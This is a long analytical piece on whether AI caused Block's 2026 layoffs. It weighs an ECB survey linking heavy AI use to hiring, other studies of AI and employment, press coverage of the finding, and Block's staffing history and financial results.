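| 100 other firms | 40 firms, of which 16 added staff | 60 firms, of which 6 added staff | 22 |

Firms that use AI heavily are six percentage points more likely to add staff than other firms. The gap disappears when comparing firms with the same sales trend. In both groups, 40% of firms with rising sales added staff, as did 10% of firms without rising sales.

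If heavy users simply happened to have more popular products, AI had no effect on hiring. The comparison with sales held fixed correctly gives zero, and the simple comparison is wrong because the extra hiring came from the products' popularity. If AI instead helped 20 of the heavy users win customers, it raised hiring by six points. The simple comparison is then right, and holding sales fixed hides the effect. The survey answers would be identical in both cases.

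There is some evidence that AI can raise sales. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) studied American firms between 2010 and 2018. According to the literature table in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), they found that firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly through product innovation. Lebastard and Sondermann also suggest that some firms use AI to scale up their output. If so, by controlling for turnover they removed part of the hiring they were looking for. Their control for investment raises the same problem, because a firm's investment includes its spending on AI.

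The remaining positive gap of four points is also odd. If two firms have the same sales growth and AI has raised output per worker at one of them, that firm should need fewer people. The gap therefore needs another explanation, such as hiring people to introduce AI or hiring ahead of expected sales.

The control for turnover growth may also have been too coarse. The survey records only whether turnover rose, fell or stayed the same, so a company whose sales grew by 2% counts the same as one whose sales grew by 50%. If the fastest-growing companies were more often heavy users, some of the four-point difference still reflects their faster growth.

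An advantage that neither team recorded, such as better management, could inflate both the four-point and 21-point estimates, so the true effect could be smaller than four points, or even negative.

### How growth could come first

Under reverse causation, growth leads firms to use AI. A company with rising profits has money for new software, and one that is expanding can introduce AI as it sets up new teams and systems. Firms' use of internal funds to pay for AI fits this explanation, since firms that have done well have more of these funds. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms drawing on internal funds were about nine percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not. In the ECB's survey of May and June 2026, 72% of firms cited internal funds for AI investment over the coming year, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB survey finds tighter lending conditions for euro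 area firms* (2026).

Firms' hiring before they had an AI tool provides more direct evidence. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 mostly large firms that already stored their software code with the company GitHub. They recorded when each firm bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that went on sale to large organisations in January 2023. Firms that bought Copilot early had already been hiring more people each month before it existed. Anyone who compared them with other firms only after the purchase would have credited some of that earlier difference to Copilot.

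The ECB survey also cannot rule out that firms grew first and adopted AI later, because the ECB did not ask them when they started using AI. A firm that hired in October and adopted AI in November would have given the same answers as one that adopted AI in 2023 and hired as a result.

Reverse causation can also make AI look worse for jobs than it is. A firm in trouble may turn to AI to save on wages, but it would have shrunk even without it. Such firms were probably a minority of heavy users, since heavy users had stronger sales and profits than other firms.

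Some types of firm, most clearly young firms and technology firms, also use AI heavily and would be growing without it. Lebastard and Sondermann controlled for age and sector, but they do not say how finely they divided the sectors. The survey's standard division has only four: industry, construction, trade and services, with software developers in the same group as hotels and haulage firms. If they used that division, their controls would not have removed the effect of a boom in software.

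Neither set of controls includes ownership. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms backed by venture capital were among the most advanced users of AI. Investors fund these companies so that they can expand quickly, and much of the money goes on staff.

The survey is also only a snapshot. A firm that introduced AI in early 2025, cut a tenth of its staff by the summer and then kept its headcount steady would have reported no change in December. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a snapshot cannot show longer-term shifts or the risk that AI will displace workers later.

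Competition can also widen the gap. When a heavy AI user wins business from a rival, the rival's job losses lower the employment figure for the comparison group.

### A study designed to find the cause

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of AI on European firms. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published their working paper in January 2026. They used an annual European Investment Bank (EIB) survey of non-financial firms, about 12,000 in the European Union and 800 in the United States, and matched the 2019–2024 answers with the firms' accounts.

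A firm counted as an adopter if it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business. These adopters were larger than other firms on average, invested more per employee and were more often innovators, so a simple comparison would have had the same weaknesses as the ECB's. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore replaced each European firm's actual use of AI with a prediction based on American firms:

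1. For each European firm, they took the American firms in the same sector and size class.
2. From these they picked the five most similar. They matched on investment per employee, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, whether it had introduced new products or processes, and whether it had a formal system for monitoring its performance.
3. If most of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself.
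4. They compared predicted adopters with predicted non-adopters. In the main version they held fixed size class, age group, total assets, profitability, debt, the growth of fixed assets, and the combination of country, sector and year.

The reasoning is that a European firm's good fortune cannot influence what American firms do. If a Spanish wholesaler wins a big contract and spends the profit on AI, that does not affect whether wholesalers in Ohio use AI. Predictions based on American firms should therefore be free of that kind of reverse causation.

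The table shows the differences between adopters and other firms. Every row holds fixed the size class, age group and combination of country, sector and year. "Controls" means the financial measures from the accounts.

| Measure of AI adoption | Turnover per employee | Number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' actual use, without controls | about 16% higher | about 13% higher |
| Firms' actual use, with controls | 2.8% higher | 7.9% higher |
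| Predicted use, without controls | about 16% higher | 5.3% higher |
| Predicted use, with controls | 4.1% higher | 1.2% lower, not significant |

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude from the last row that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment in the short run. They draw no conclusion about longer-term effects. The 4% is a difference in turnover per employee and is unrelated to the four-point gap in hiring in the March post.

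The employment estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 1%. This is evidence against large job losses at firms using these technologies before 2025, but it doesn't support the idea that AI leads firms to hire. Firms that actually used AI had about 8% more employees than similar firms that did not, but this difference disappeared when the economists used the predictions instead of actual use. If the method works, the firms using AI were larger for reasons other than AI, and similar reasons could explain the positive gap in the ECB survey.

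The two studies also found AI's effects in firms of different sizes. Aldasoro and colleagues found productivity gains of about 8% in large firms and 4% in medium-sized ones, and no significant gain in smaller ones. In the ECB survey, small firms accounted for the extra hiring, so higher productivity from AI is unlikely to explain it.

However, the method has a serious weakness because the final comparison does not hold fixed the four characteristics of European firms that the economists used for matching. Two European firms in the same sector, size class and year are matched from the same pool of American firms, so if only one is predicted to use AI, it is because they differ in those characteristics. A well-managed, innovative firm is matched with well-managed, innovative American firms, which use AI more often. If it is also more productive, the calculation attributes to AI a result that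 may come from good management.

One of the paper's results supports this objection. Firms that used AI were 3.5 percentage points more likely than others to have introduced something new to the firm, while firms predicted to use AI were 7.8 points more likely. If AI caused the innovation, we would not expect predicted use to have a stronger link with it than actual use does. The result makes sense if the prediction partly measures innovation, which was one of the characteristics used to make it.

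Comparing predicted adopters with predicted non-adopters can also understate the effect of using AI, because some firms in each group were predicted wrongly. If predicted adopters were only 20 percentage points more likely than the others to use AI, a 1.2% difference in employment between the groups would imply an effect of 6% at the firms whose use of AI actually differed. The margin of error would also be five times as large, and the range would include a fall in employment of about 16%. Aldasoro and colleagues do not make this adjustment or report how often the predictions were right, so their finding of "no effect on employment" is less precise than it looks.

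The choice of controls affects this result too. Predicted adopters had 5.3% more employees without the financial controls and 1.2% fewer with them. One of those controls is the firm's total assets in the previous year, which could already have grown because of AI. Controlling for size class is a bigger problem, because the classes are based on number of employees. If AI helps a firm grow from 40 people to 60, the firm moves from the small class to the medium one and is compared with other medium-sized firms, so the result leaves out part of its growth.

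Most of the answers date from before generative AI was common in offices, and "big data analytics" includes tools that few people would now call AI. The study is useful mainly as a warning about simple comparisons. It is much weaker evidence that AI has no effect on employment, and even weaker for firms using the tools of late 2025.

### Following the same firms over time

More convincing evidence would follow the same firms from before they adopted AI until well afterwards. Economists could use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in headcount at adopters with the change at other firms over the same period. This removes the effect of every lasting difference between firms, such as a better location or a more capable owner, even if nobody has measured it.

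In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) studied Italian firms with at least 50 employees, about 11% of which reported using AI in 2024. Using employee counts from social security records, they found no detectable effect of AI on total employment, although white-collar employment rose and blue-collar employment fell.

Tracking firms over time can still mislead if firms choose when to adopt AI. Raymond and Dillon show this with two simple comparisons between firms that bought Copilot and firms that never did. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. The first figure suggests that AI destroys jobs and the second that it creates them, but both largely reflect the technology boom of 2021, when the future buyers hired unusually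 fast. Their hiring then fell back towards normal, but the people they had hired stayed.

To get around this, Raymond and Dillon needed something that affected when firms bought Copilot but was unrelated to how fast they were growing. They used the dates of GitHub's contract reviews, which GitHub and its customers had set before Copilot went on sale. A large firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve new software, and they are already dealing with GitHub during a review, so adding a product then takes less effort. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their first review after the launch with firms still waiting for theirs.

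A year after the review, reviewed firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference came from the roughly one in five firms that bought it because of the review. Raymond and Dillon estimated that quarterly technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 60% to a rise of 9%. They detected no change in the number of technical staff or in how many left. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the reviews, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

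This design also avoids the dilemma over sales. The review dates had no apparent connection with how well a firm was doing, so Raymond and Dillon did not need to hold sales fixed, and their estimate still includes any hiring that Copilot caused by raising sales. But their result covers one tool and one group of employees, at firms with about 8,000 staff on average, and we can't infer from it what happened at a small European company that used AI to develop new products. It is relevant to the ECB finding mainly because growing firms did adopt AI earlier, and the apparent effect on jobs changed once the economists accounted for this.

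The ECB could do part of such a study with the firms that answer its survey repeatedly. It would need to ask each firm when it began using AI and how heavily, then follow enough of them for several years.

The ECB already has one source of random variation in the December experiment, in which a randomly chosen half of the firms were told how many similar firms had invested in AI. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports that these firms planned to put 1.8 percentage points more of their own investment into AI than the other half did. In later rounds, the ECB could check whether the two halves went on to hire differently.

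The experiment is probably too small to settle the question, though. Significant users planned to put 20% of their investment into AI and non-users 4%, a gap of 16 points. Suppose that the entire 21-point gap in hiring were an effect of AI and grew in proportion to planned spending. The extra 1.8 points of investment would then raise the share of firms adding staff by

21 × 1.8 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

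With about 1,650 firms in each half, the difference would have to be nearly three points to stand out from chance. But even if the true gap were four points, the expected difference would be less than half a point. A stronger test would be to give a random group of firms free AI tools and training, then compare their headcount over time with that of a second group that receives the same help a year or two later.

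Even that would not account for jobs won from competitors. To account for them, researchers could offer the tools to nearly all firms in some local industries and none in others, then count the total jobs in each industry.

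## How was the finding used against Block's explanation, and does the argument hold?

News agencies reported the ECB post on 4 March, the day it appeared, without mentioning Block. Later that week the technology site Tom's Hardware used it to dispute Dorsey's account of the layoffs, and drew a much stronger conclusion than Lebastard and Sondermann had. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that Block was typical of companies that use AI heavily, but it is weak evidence against the claim that AI led Block to cut its staff.

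### The first reports

Reuters reported that growing use of AI might be creating some euro zone jobs instead of destroying them, but it also cited a study by Germany's Ifo Institute in which more than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. The version run by Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ, *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*, gives no figure for the extra hiring and doesn't mention that AI users as a whole were no different from non-users. Reuters also wrote that heavy users were more likely to take on staff "in the near term", although the firms were describing changes that had already happened.

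Reuters quoted Lebastard and Sondermann's summary that heavy users tend "to hire rather than fire". The phrase is easy to misread. In the invented example used earlier, 24% of heavy users grew, 12% shrank, and nearly two-thirds did neither. Among the other firms, 20% grew and 15% shrank, so they also tended to hire rather than fire, though somewhat less often than heavy users.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) was more cautious. Its story, published by Free Malaysia Today as *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026), opened with AI's minor effect on European employment so far and closed with the economists' warning about the longer term. AFP named Amazon and the German insurer Allianz as companies that had cited AI when cutting jobs. It also included the result for firms that use AI to save on labour, but described their aim as "cutting jobs", whereas the survey option was reducing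 personnel costs.

The copies of the AFP story differ on the size of the survey. Free Malaysia Today gave 3,500 firms, the number in the ECB's post until the bank corrected it that afternoon, while eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now* gave 5,000. Both compared heavy users with the "average", which Lebastard and Sondermann did not do explicitly. The Brussels Times also printed the uncorrected 3,500, and wrote that heavy users were more likely to hire "in the long term". The second error was more serious, because the economists were least sure about the long term.

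### How Tom's Hardware brought in Block

Jon Martindale's article for Tom's Hardware began with Dorsey's layoffs. Martindale quoted Dorsey's statement that a much smaller team could do more with AI tools, described it as coated in "AI washing", and then presented the ECB post as evidence that fears about AI and jobs may be overblown. He concluded that businesses were using AI "as a scapegoat" for poor decisions, trade disruption and AI investments that had not paid off. The technology site Implicator made the same argument more bluntly, saying America's "layoff alibi" had collapsed.

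Lebastard and Sondermann did not examine any company's reasons for layoffs. They mentioned the cuts at Amazon and Target without disputing the companies' explanation, and they accepted that some firms may use AI to replace workers.

Tom's Hardware correctly reported the 4% figure and the lack of a significant difference between AI users in general and non-users. Other claims in the article have no basis in the post, including that the firms using AI most were "the largest job creators". Lebastard and Sondermann estimated how likely a firm was to have grown, and did not count jobs.

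Figures that Ferrando and colleagues published in July do give a weaker version of this claim some support. Multiplying each group's net percentage of growing firms by its share of the weighted sample, from significant users down to non-users, gives

(0.07 × 25) + (0.31 × 2) + (0.33 × 5) + (0.27 × 0) ≈ 4.0.

Heavy users, with 7% of the weight, contributed 1.75 of those four points, more than two-fifths of the surplus of growing firms over shrinking ones. But these figures are counts of firms and don't reflect how many people each one added.

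Martindale also wrote that firms investing in "the AI industry" were more likely to hire, which sounds like buying shares in AI companies, but the survey asked about firms' own investment in AI technology. He attributed to the ECB economists the view that companies would be adding staff if AI were raising productivity. The economists did not discuss productivity in their post. They began by noting that AI might either replace workers or create new kinds of jobs.

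In one passage, Martindale writes that heavy users of AI hire more people "as productivity increases". By the end of the article, he says the expected productivity gains have not appeared, and he treats this as a reason to disbelieve companies that attribute layoffs to AI. Both claims could be true of different firms, but he doesn't explain which firms he means.

### Did heavy users hire because they had become more productive?

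Ferrando and colleagues tested the link between AI and productivity in their July paper. SAFE has no question on productivity, so they inferred it from whether a firm said its turnover and number of employees had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If turnover had risen while employment had not, or had stayed the same while employment fell, they classed the firm as productive, because its sales per employee had probably gone up.

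| | Employees fell | Employees unchanged | Employees rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover rose | Productive | Productive | Left out |
| Turnover unchanged | Productive | Left out | Not productive |
| Turnover fell | Left out | Not productive | Not productive |

They left out firms whose turnover and employment had both risen, both fallen or both stayed the same, because the survey answers don't show which changed more.

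The measure is crude but follows the wider economy reasonably well. The share of firms classed as productive fell to 21% in 2020, during the pandemic, and peaked at 43% in 2022, when productivity in the euro area recovered. Ferrando and colleagues also matched firms' answers with their accounts for 2014 to 2022 and found higher value added per employee at the firms they had classed as productive. This second check is weaker support because it compares levels of productivity, while the survey measure is meant to capture changes.

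On average, AI users did not differ significantly from non-users in productivity. In information technology, communications and research, however, AI users were more likely to be productive than non-users of similar size in the same country. Ferrando and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption is "positively associated with firm productivity", but their results for all firms do not support such a broad statement.

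Even within technology and research, the result is hard to attribute to AI, because firms that were only experimenting with it did about as well as heavy users. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the first step in adopting AI may matter most. It is at least as likely that firms in this sector that try new tools were already doing better than those that don't.

These results don't support the idea that heavy users were hiring because AI had made them more productive, but they don't refute it either, because the column for firms that added employees has no "Productive" cell. The calculation would therefore leave out a company that doubled its sales with 10% more staff, which is the kind of company Martindale was describing. It would also count a company as productive if it cut two-fifths of its staff and kept its sales steady, whether AI had taken over the work or the remaining staff were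 working longer hours.

Economists at the ECB (2026) later cited the March finding alongside Aldasoro and colleagues' study. The firms with the productivity gains were larger than those doing the extra hiring, so the two findings together do not make Martindale's case.

### The steps of the argument

Martindale did not set out his argument formally, but to count against Block's explanation it has to go roughly like this:

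1. European firms that use AI heavily are more likely than other firms to be adding staff.
2. Using AI heavily therefore does not lead companies to need fewer people.
3. Block says that AI let it cut two-fifths of its staff.
4. Block's real reason must therefore have been something else.

The first step of the argument is a fair statement of the finding. The second doesn't follow from it, because a single round of survey answers cannot establish that AI caused the difference in hiring between firms that use it and firms that don't. The second step also assumes that an average across firms holds for every company.

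Even if AI did lead heavy users to hire more on average, the fourth step would not follow. In the invented example, 12 of every 100 heavy users shrank. AI might have caused all 12 reductions or none of them, and the survey answers would be the same, because interviewers did not ask why a workforce had changed. A firm that cut two-fifths of its staff would also look the same in the survey as one that lost a single employee.

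The ECB drew its firms from a business register, while journalists were writing about Block because it had just made an unusually large job cut. The finding that AI-using firms tend to hire more doesn't help explain why a particular firm made such a cut.

The finding is weaker evidence against Dorsey because Lebastard and Sondermann also found that firms using AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. Dorsey was describing something similar, a company that could do its work with far fewer people. AFP and The Brussels Times reported the result about cost-cutting firms. Tom's Hardware left it out, although it is the result in the post most relevant to Block.

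However, it doesn't confirm Dorsey's explanation. A manager who had already decided to shrink the firm might well name personnel costs as a reason for using AI, and the cuts would have happened with or without AI. Block may not belong in this group, either. According to LeadDev, Dorsey also wrote that the new tools called for "smaller and flatter teams". A manager who saw things that way could have told the ECB's interviewers that the firm used AI to improve its core processes.

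### Would Block have been in the survey?

Block could not have been in the ECB's survey, because it is an American company and the survey covers firms in the euro area. A European company in the same line of business would probably have been left out too. The ECB excludes financial and insurance activities, which form section K of NACE, the EU's standard classification of industries. World of Taxonomy's *66.19 Other activities auxiliary to financial service activities* shows that this section includes processing and settling financial transactions, "including for credit card transactions". The American classification also counts this work as finance. *522320 Financial Transactions Processing, Reserve, and Clearinghouse Activities* covers credit card processing and electronic payment services.

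A company's class depends on its main activity, so there is some room for doubt. A subsidiary that mainly wrote software for shops could come under information and communication, which the survey does cover.

The exclusion matters less than it first appears, because much of the work at a payments company is the same as at a software company, such as writing code, designing products and answering customers' questions. If AI affects those jobs at software firms, it probably affects them at Block. The closest match in the survey is the group of firms in information technology, communications and research, where AI users were more likely than non-users to have sales growing faster than headcount. That is a mild form of what Dorsey described, and it counts against the argument that journalists based on the March post. But many of those firms may have sold more with the same number of people, which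 is a much smaller change than dismissing two-fifths of them.

Size is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. The extra hiring came from small firms, so the 4% was not a finding about companies of Block's size. A June Reuters report, which Asharq Al-Awsat ran as *Intense AI Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find*, described the typical intensive user as a small, young, service-oriented company. Block provides services, but it was 17 years old and had over 10,000 employees, about 40 times the ECB's threshold for a large firm.

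### From Europe to the United States

Lebastard and Sondermann wrote that studies of Europe and America are difficult to compare because the scale of investment in AI and the extent and timing of its adoption "all differ significantly". They gave this as one reason why their results looked more positive than some others. The same caution applies equally to using their results against an American company, but Tom's Hardware did not mention it.

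Investment figures support them. Ferrando and colleagues cite research showing that digital investment made up about 13% of all investment in the euro area in 2025 and 27% in the United States. But they also cite a survey in which about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, the same share as in the euro area. American companies may therefore differ from euro area companies less in whether they use AI than in how much they spend on it.

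Consultation with employees could also affect the comparison by delaying layoffs in Europe. A firm that decided in October 2025 to replace 50 people with software might still have employed all of them when the interviewer called in early December.

Some American evidence supports the critics. The ECB economists who discussed the March finding also cited Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that AI raised employment at the American firms that adopted it, though the effects differed widely between occupations. If that is right, the positive average is not limited to Europe, but an average cannot show what happened at Block.

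### What the finding does count against

The economist Claudia Sahm (2026) made a better argument against Dorsey in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, published the day the ECB post came out. She disputed his prediction that most companies would soon make similar cuts, arguing that Block "is not representative" of American businesses and had other options. Her argument would hold even if Block was telling the truth about its own layoffs.

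The ECB survey is useful evidence for this narrower argument. Among significant users, the share of firms that grew was 25 percentage points higher than the share that shrank. The two shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so if S is the percentage that shrank,

S + (S + 25) ≤ 100, which gives S ≤ 37.5.

At most 37.5% of heavy users (weighted by employment) could have shrunk that quarter, and that assumes none kept its workforce unchanged. The true figure was probably much lower, because many firms report no change in most quarters. This holds whether or not AI caused the growth. It was therefore wrong to treat Block as an example of what heavy users of AI were generally doing at the end of 2025, at least in the euro area.

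The time that AI typically saves workers is also too small to explain by itself a cut as deep as Block's. In an ECB survey of consumers in 11 euro area countries, workers who used AI said it saved them a median of three hours a week (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). That is 7.5% of a 40-hour week. For just under 6,000 people to do all the work that 10,205 had done, AI would have to save about 41% of the hours. Block was building its own tools, which may have saved much more time than a chatbot saves a typical office worker, and it may also have dropped some of the work.

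The survey is better evidence that Block was not typical than that Dorsey's forecast was wrong. Dorsey was predicting what companies would do by early 2027, with tools whose abilities were, in the words quoted by Tom's Hardware, "compounding faster every week". The firms in the survey were describing the last quarter of 2025. Their answers show that heavy use of AI had not generally led to smaller workforces by then, so Dorsey was predicting a change. He gave little evidence that it was coming, though Lebastard and Sondermann did not rule it out.

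## How much of Block's cut was due to AI?

AI probably explains part of Block's cut, most clearly among its software engineers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Block had been shrinking since 2024, after Dorsey admitted that it had grown too fast, and the productivity gain its executives reported around the time of the cut was too small to account for such a deep cut. The public evidence does not show how many of the 4,000 jobs were lost to each cause.

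### What executives said the tools could do

In his note to staff, which FOX 5 NY's *Block layoffs* (2026) quotes at length, Dorsey attributed the cut to both software and flatter teams, which a company can create with or without AI. In its February letter to shareholders, Block said it was acting now instead of "tentatively over the coming months and years". Block therefore probably cut some of the jobs because of what it expected AI to do later.

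The main tool was Goose, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), which Block began building in early 2024. According to Fortune (2026), output per engineer had risen 40% since September 2025, and a team had built a model for judging lending risk in a fraction of the three months such work used to take.

A 40% gain is large, but it doesn't justify a cut of 41%. If each engineer produces 1.4 times as much, the same work needs

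1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71

of the engineers, or 29% fewer. The 40% also applied only to engineers, and Block gave no comparable figure for customer support, recruiting or legal work in its February or May letters.

Stronger figures came after the layoffs. In Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains the shareholder letter of 7 May, Dorsey wrote that changes to live code per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. Part of that rise could be simple arithmetic, because an average goes up when the least productive people leave, even if nobody works faster. But this can't account for all of it. Suppose that Block cut its engineers by the same 41% as its whole staff, and that those who left had made no changes at all. The average would then have risen 1.7-fold. A 2.5-fold rise means that the remaining engineers made about

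0.59 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5

times as many changes as the full team had made in January.

This is the best evidence that AI changed how Block works, although a count of changes is a poor measure of useful work. An AI agent can split one job into ten small changes, or write code that customers never notice. Block also reported that Builderbot, a tool that manages AI work across its code, was making 15% of the changes almost by itself, with people deciding only whether to release them. By June, agents were helping to write and review nearly all of Block's code changes, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*. An agent's help with a change may save an engineer five minutes or a week, so that share can't be converted into a number of jobs.

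### Which jobs went

Block did not break the cuts down by team in its February letter. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that the company had no overall percentage target. She said managers had drawn up plans that protected the reliability of Block's systems, its legal compliance and ability to develop new products.

Some staff accounts are hard to reconcile with such careful planning. Richard Hesse, an engineer, was the only person left in his area and persuaded Block's leaders to rehire colleagues, according to Crypto Briefing's *Jack Dorsey’s Block brings back a few workers after mass layoffs*. Another employee said Block had called their dismissal a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees*. If AI had taken over the work in Hesse's area, he would not have needed his colleagues back. But only about four people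 had returned by mid-March, or one in a thousand of those cut, and a reorganisation of this size would produce a few such mistakes whatever its cause.

Block also laid off people who were building its AI. O'Brien, a member of the Goose team who had joined weeks earlier, told Fortune (2026) that her group had been quickly releasing new automations. She did not blame Block's leaders and compared the decision to a "light switch". Goose may have made some of its own developers unnecessary. But Block had been recruiting for the team shortly before the cut, which suggests a sudden change of plan more than a gradual decline in the need for staff.

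Meanwhile, in the first quarter, Block expanded the sales team that visits shops and restaurants, both in the United States and abroad, because those salespeople were bringing in profitable business. That is consistent with AI replacing desk work but not face-to-face work. It is also consistent with a company moving money between departments for ordinary business reasons.

### A workforce that was already shrinking

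Block, then called Square, had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019. By late 2023 it had about 13,000, partly because it had bought companies, including the lender Afterpay. Dorsey told staff that year that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to Fortune (2024). He strictly capped headcount, closed Cash App in Britain and began several rounds of layoffs.

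Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) in The Block, a cryptocurrency news site unrelated to the company. By the end of 2025, Block had 10,205 employees, about a fifth fewer than at its peak.

More cuts were under way before Dorsey announced the big one. On 7 February 2026, Fortune (2026) carried a report that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in their annual reviews, and that up to 10% of staff, or about 1,000 people, were at risk. If Block included all of them in the roughly 4,200 job cuts it later announced, they would make up about a quarter of the total.

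This history explains some of the reduction, but probably not most of it. Between late 2023 and the end of 2025, the workforce shrank by about 1,400 people a year. At that pace, Block would still have had around 8,800 employees at the end of 2026, nearly 3,000 more than Dorsey planned to keep. Either something changed at the start of 2026, or Dorsey decided to eliminate in one step a surplus he had been reducing slowly.

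Ahuja rejected the second explanation. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Fortune, which reported that gross profit per employee had risen from $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 as AI tools spread through the company. But the earlier layoffs account for a good part of that increase. Gross profit grew by 17% in 2025, while gross profit per employee grew by about a third. For both figures to be right, the number of employees used in the calculation must have fallen by about 12%:

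1.17 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 0.88.

Lending accounts for much of the rest. Block's quarterly gross profit rose by $561 million between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, and $384 million of that came from the part of the business that includes Cash App's loans. A lender with enough capital can double its loans without doubling its staff. Block also subtracts loan losses after calculating gross profit, so a rise in risky lending immediately increases gross profit per employee, whatever the loans eventually cost.

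### The share price and Bitcoin

Dorsey was also under pressure from a weak share price. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that the company had been restructuring since 2024 as its shares lagged. The shares closed at $70.94 on the day of its November 2025 results, according to The Block's *Jack Dorsey’s Block sees nearly $2 billion in bitcoin revenue in Q3*, and at $54.53 just before the February announcement, a fall of 23% in under four months. A falling share price gives managers a reason to cut costs, but it does not determine which costs they cut or by how much.

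Bitcoin is a less convincing explanation. In the last quarter of 2025, it produced only about 4% of Block's gross profit, or $118 million, on revenue of $1.98 billion. That was nearly a third of Block's revenue, but the share is high because of how Block counts bitcoin sales. When a Cash App customer buys $100 of bitcoin, Block records the whole $100 as revenue and keeps only a small margin.

Block also owns bitcoin as an investment, and a fall in the price led it to record a loss of $234 million that quarter, which reduced its net profit to $116 million. But Block still owned the bitcoin, and it records such changes in value separately from its operating profit, which was $485 million. The company also had $8.4 billion in cash and securities. The loss may have made the published results less attractive to investors, but Block did not need to cut 4,000 jobs to cover it.

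品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, shows that the bitcoin business did become less profitable later, with gross profit falling by half from a year earlier to $52 million in the third quarter of 2026. Block attributed most of that fall to its decision to lower some Cash App fees. Over the same period, a rise in the price of bitcoin added $230 million to the value of Block's holdings. Neither change had much effect on a company with a quarterly gross profit of $3.24 billion.

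### Why a company might blame AI

A company can engage in AI washing without lying outright, by exaggerating a real but small saving or counting work that it only hopes AI will do next year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the term at a summit in India in February 2026, a week before Block's announcement. He said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI was also displacing some workers. He did not know how common each was.

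The most obvious benefit of attributing layoffs to AI is a better image with investors. Managers can present the layoffs as a sign of progress instead of admitting that they hired too many people. TechSpot (2026) observed that investors usually respond well to layoffs linked to AI, though they often welcome lower costs of any kind.

Block has a second motive for crediting AI with the layoffs, because it now sells AI tools. In the autumn of 2026, Dorsey launched Builderlab, a service based on software that Block had built for its own use (商傳媒, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*, 2026). One of Block's managers expected the first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. The tools are easier to sell if Block can say that its own software lets it run on little more than half its former staff. In August, Dorsey was already telling investors that other businesses could copy the strategy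 (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). Block's claim may still be true, but its interest in selling these tools is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

Blaming AI can also frighten the remaining staff and anger the public. AI washing may therefore be common at companies that want to impress investors, while other companies may hide AI's role in cuts it did make possible.

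National figures have the same problem. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the layoffs that employers announce and records the reasons they give. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts, less than 5%. Block's 4,000 jobs alone would equal about 7% of that year's AI total, so a few large announcements can change the count substantially.

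These figures are useful for tracking how often employers name AI, but nobody checks whether AI now does the work of the people who left. The figures can overstate the number of jobs AI has replaced because they include AI washing, or understate it because they leave out companies that give another reason or stop filling vacancies.

### What happened after the cut

Block did well financially with a much smaller staff. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. Adjusted operating income is profit from the business before restructuring costs, some legal costs and a few other items.

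| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.12 billion | $6.72 billion | +10% |
| Gross profit | $2.66 billion | $3.24 billion | +22% |
| Product development costs | about $715 million | $636 million | −11% |
| Losses on loans and transactions | about $363 million | $602 million | +66% |
| Adjusted operating income | $480 million | $923 million | +92% |

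商傳媒 took Block's lower development costs and higher gross profit as a sign that AI was filling the gap left by the missing staff. But gross profit in one quarter depends mostly on products that already exist. Block could have stopped developing anything new and still earned money from its loans and card payments for some time. Gross profit growth also slowed, from 24% a year in the quarter before the cut to 22% in the third quarter of 2026.

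Savings from the layoffs may account for nearly half of the $443 million increase in Block's adjusted operating income. Block expects the layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or a little over $200 million a quarter. Without those savings, adjusted operating income would have risen by about 50% instead of 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) understated the layoffs' effect by attributing the increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

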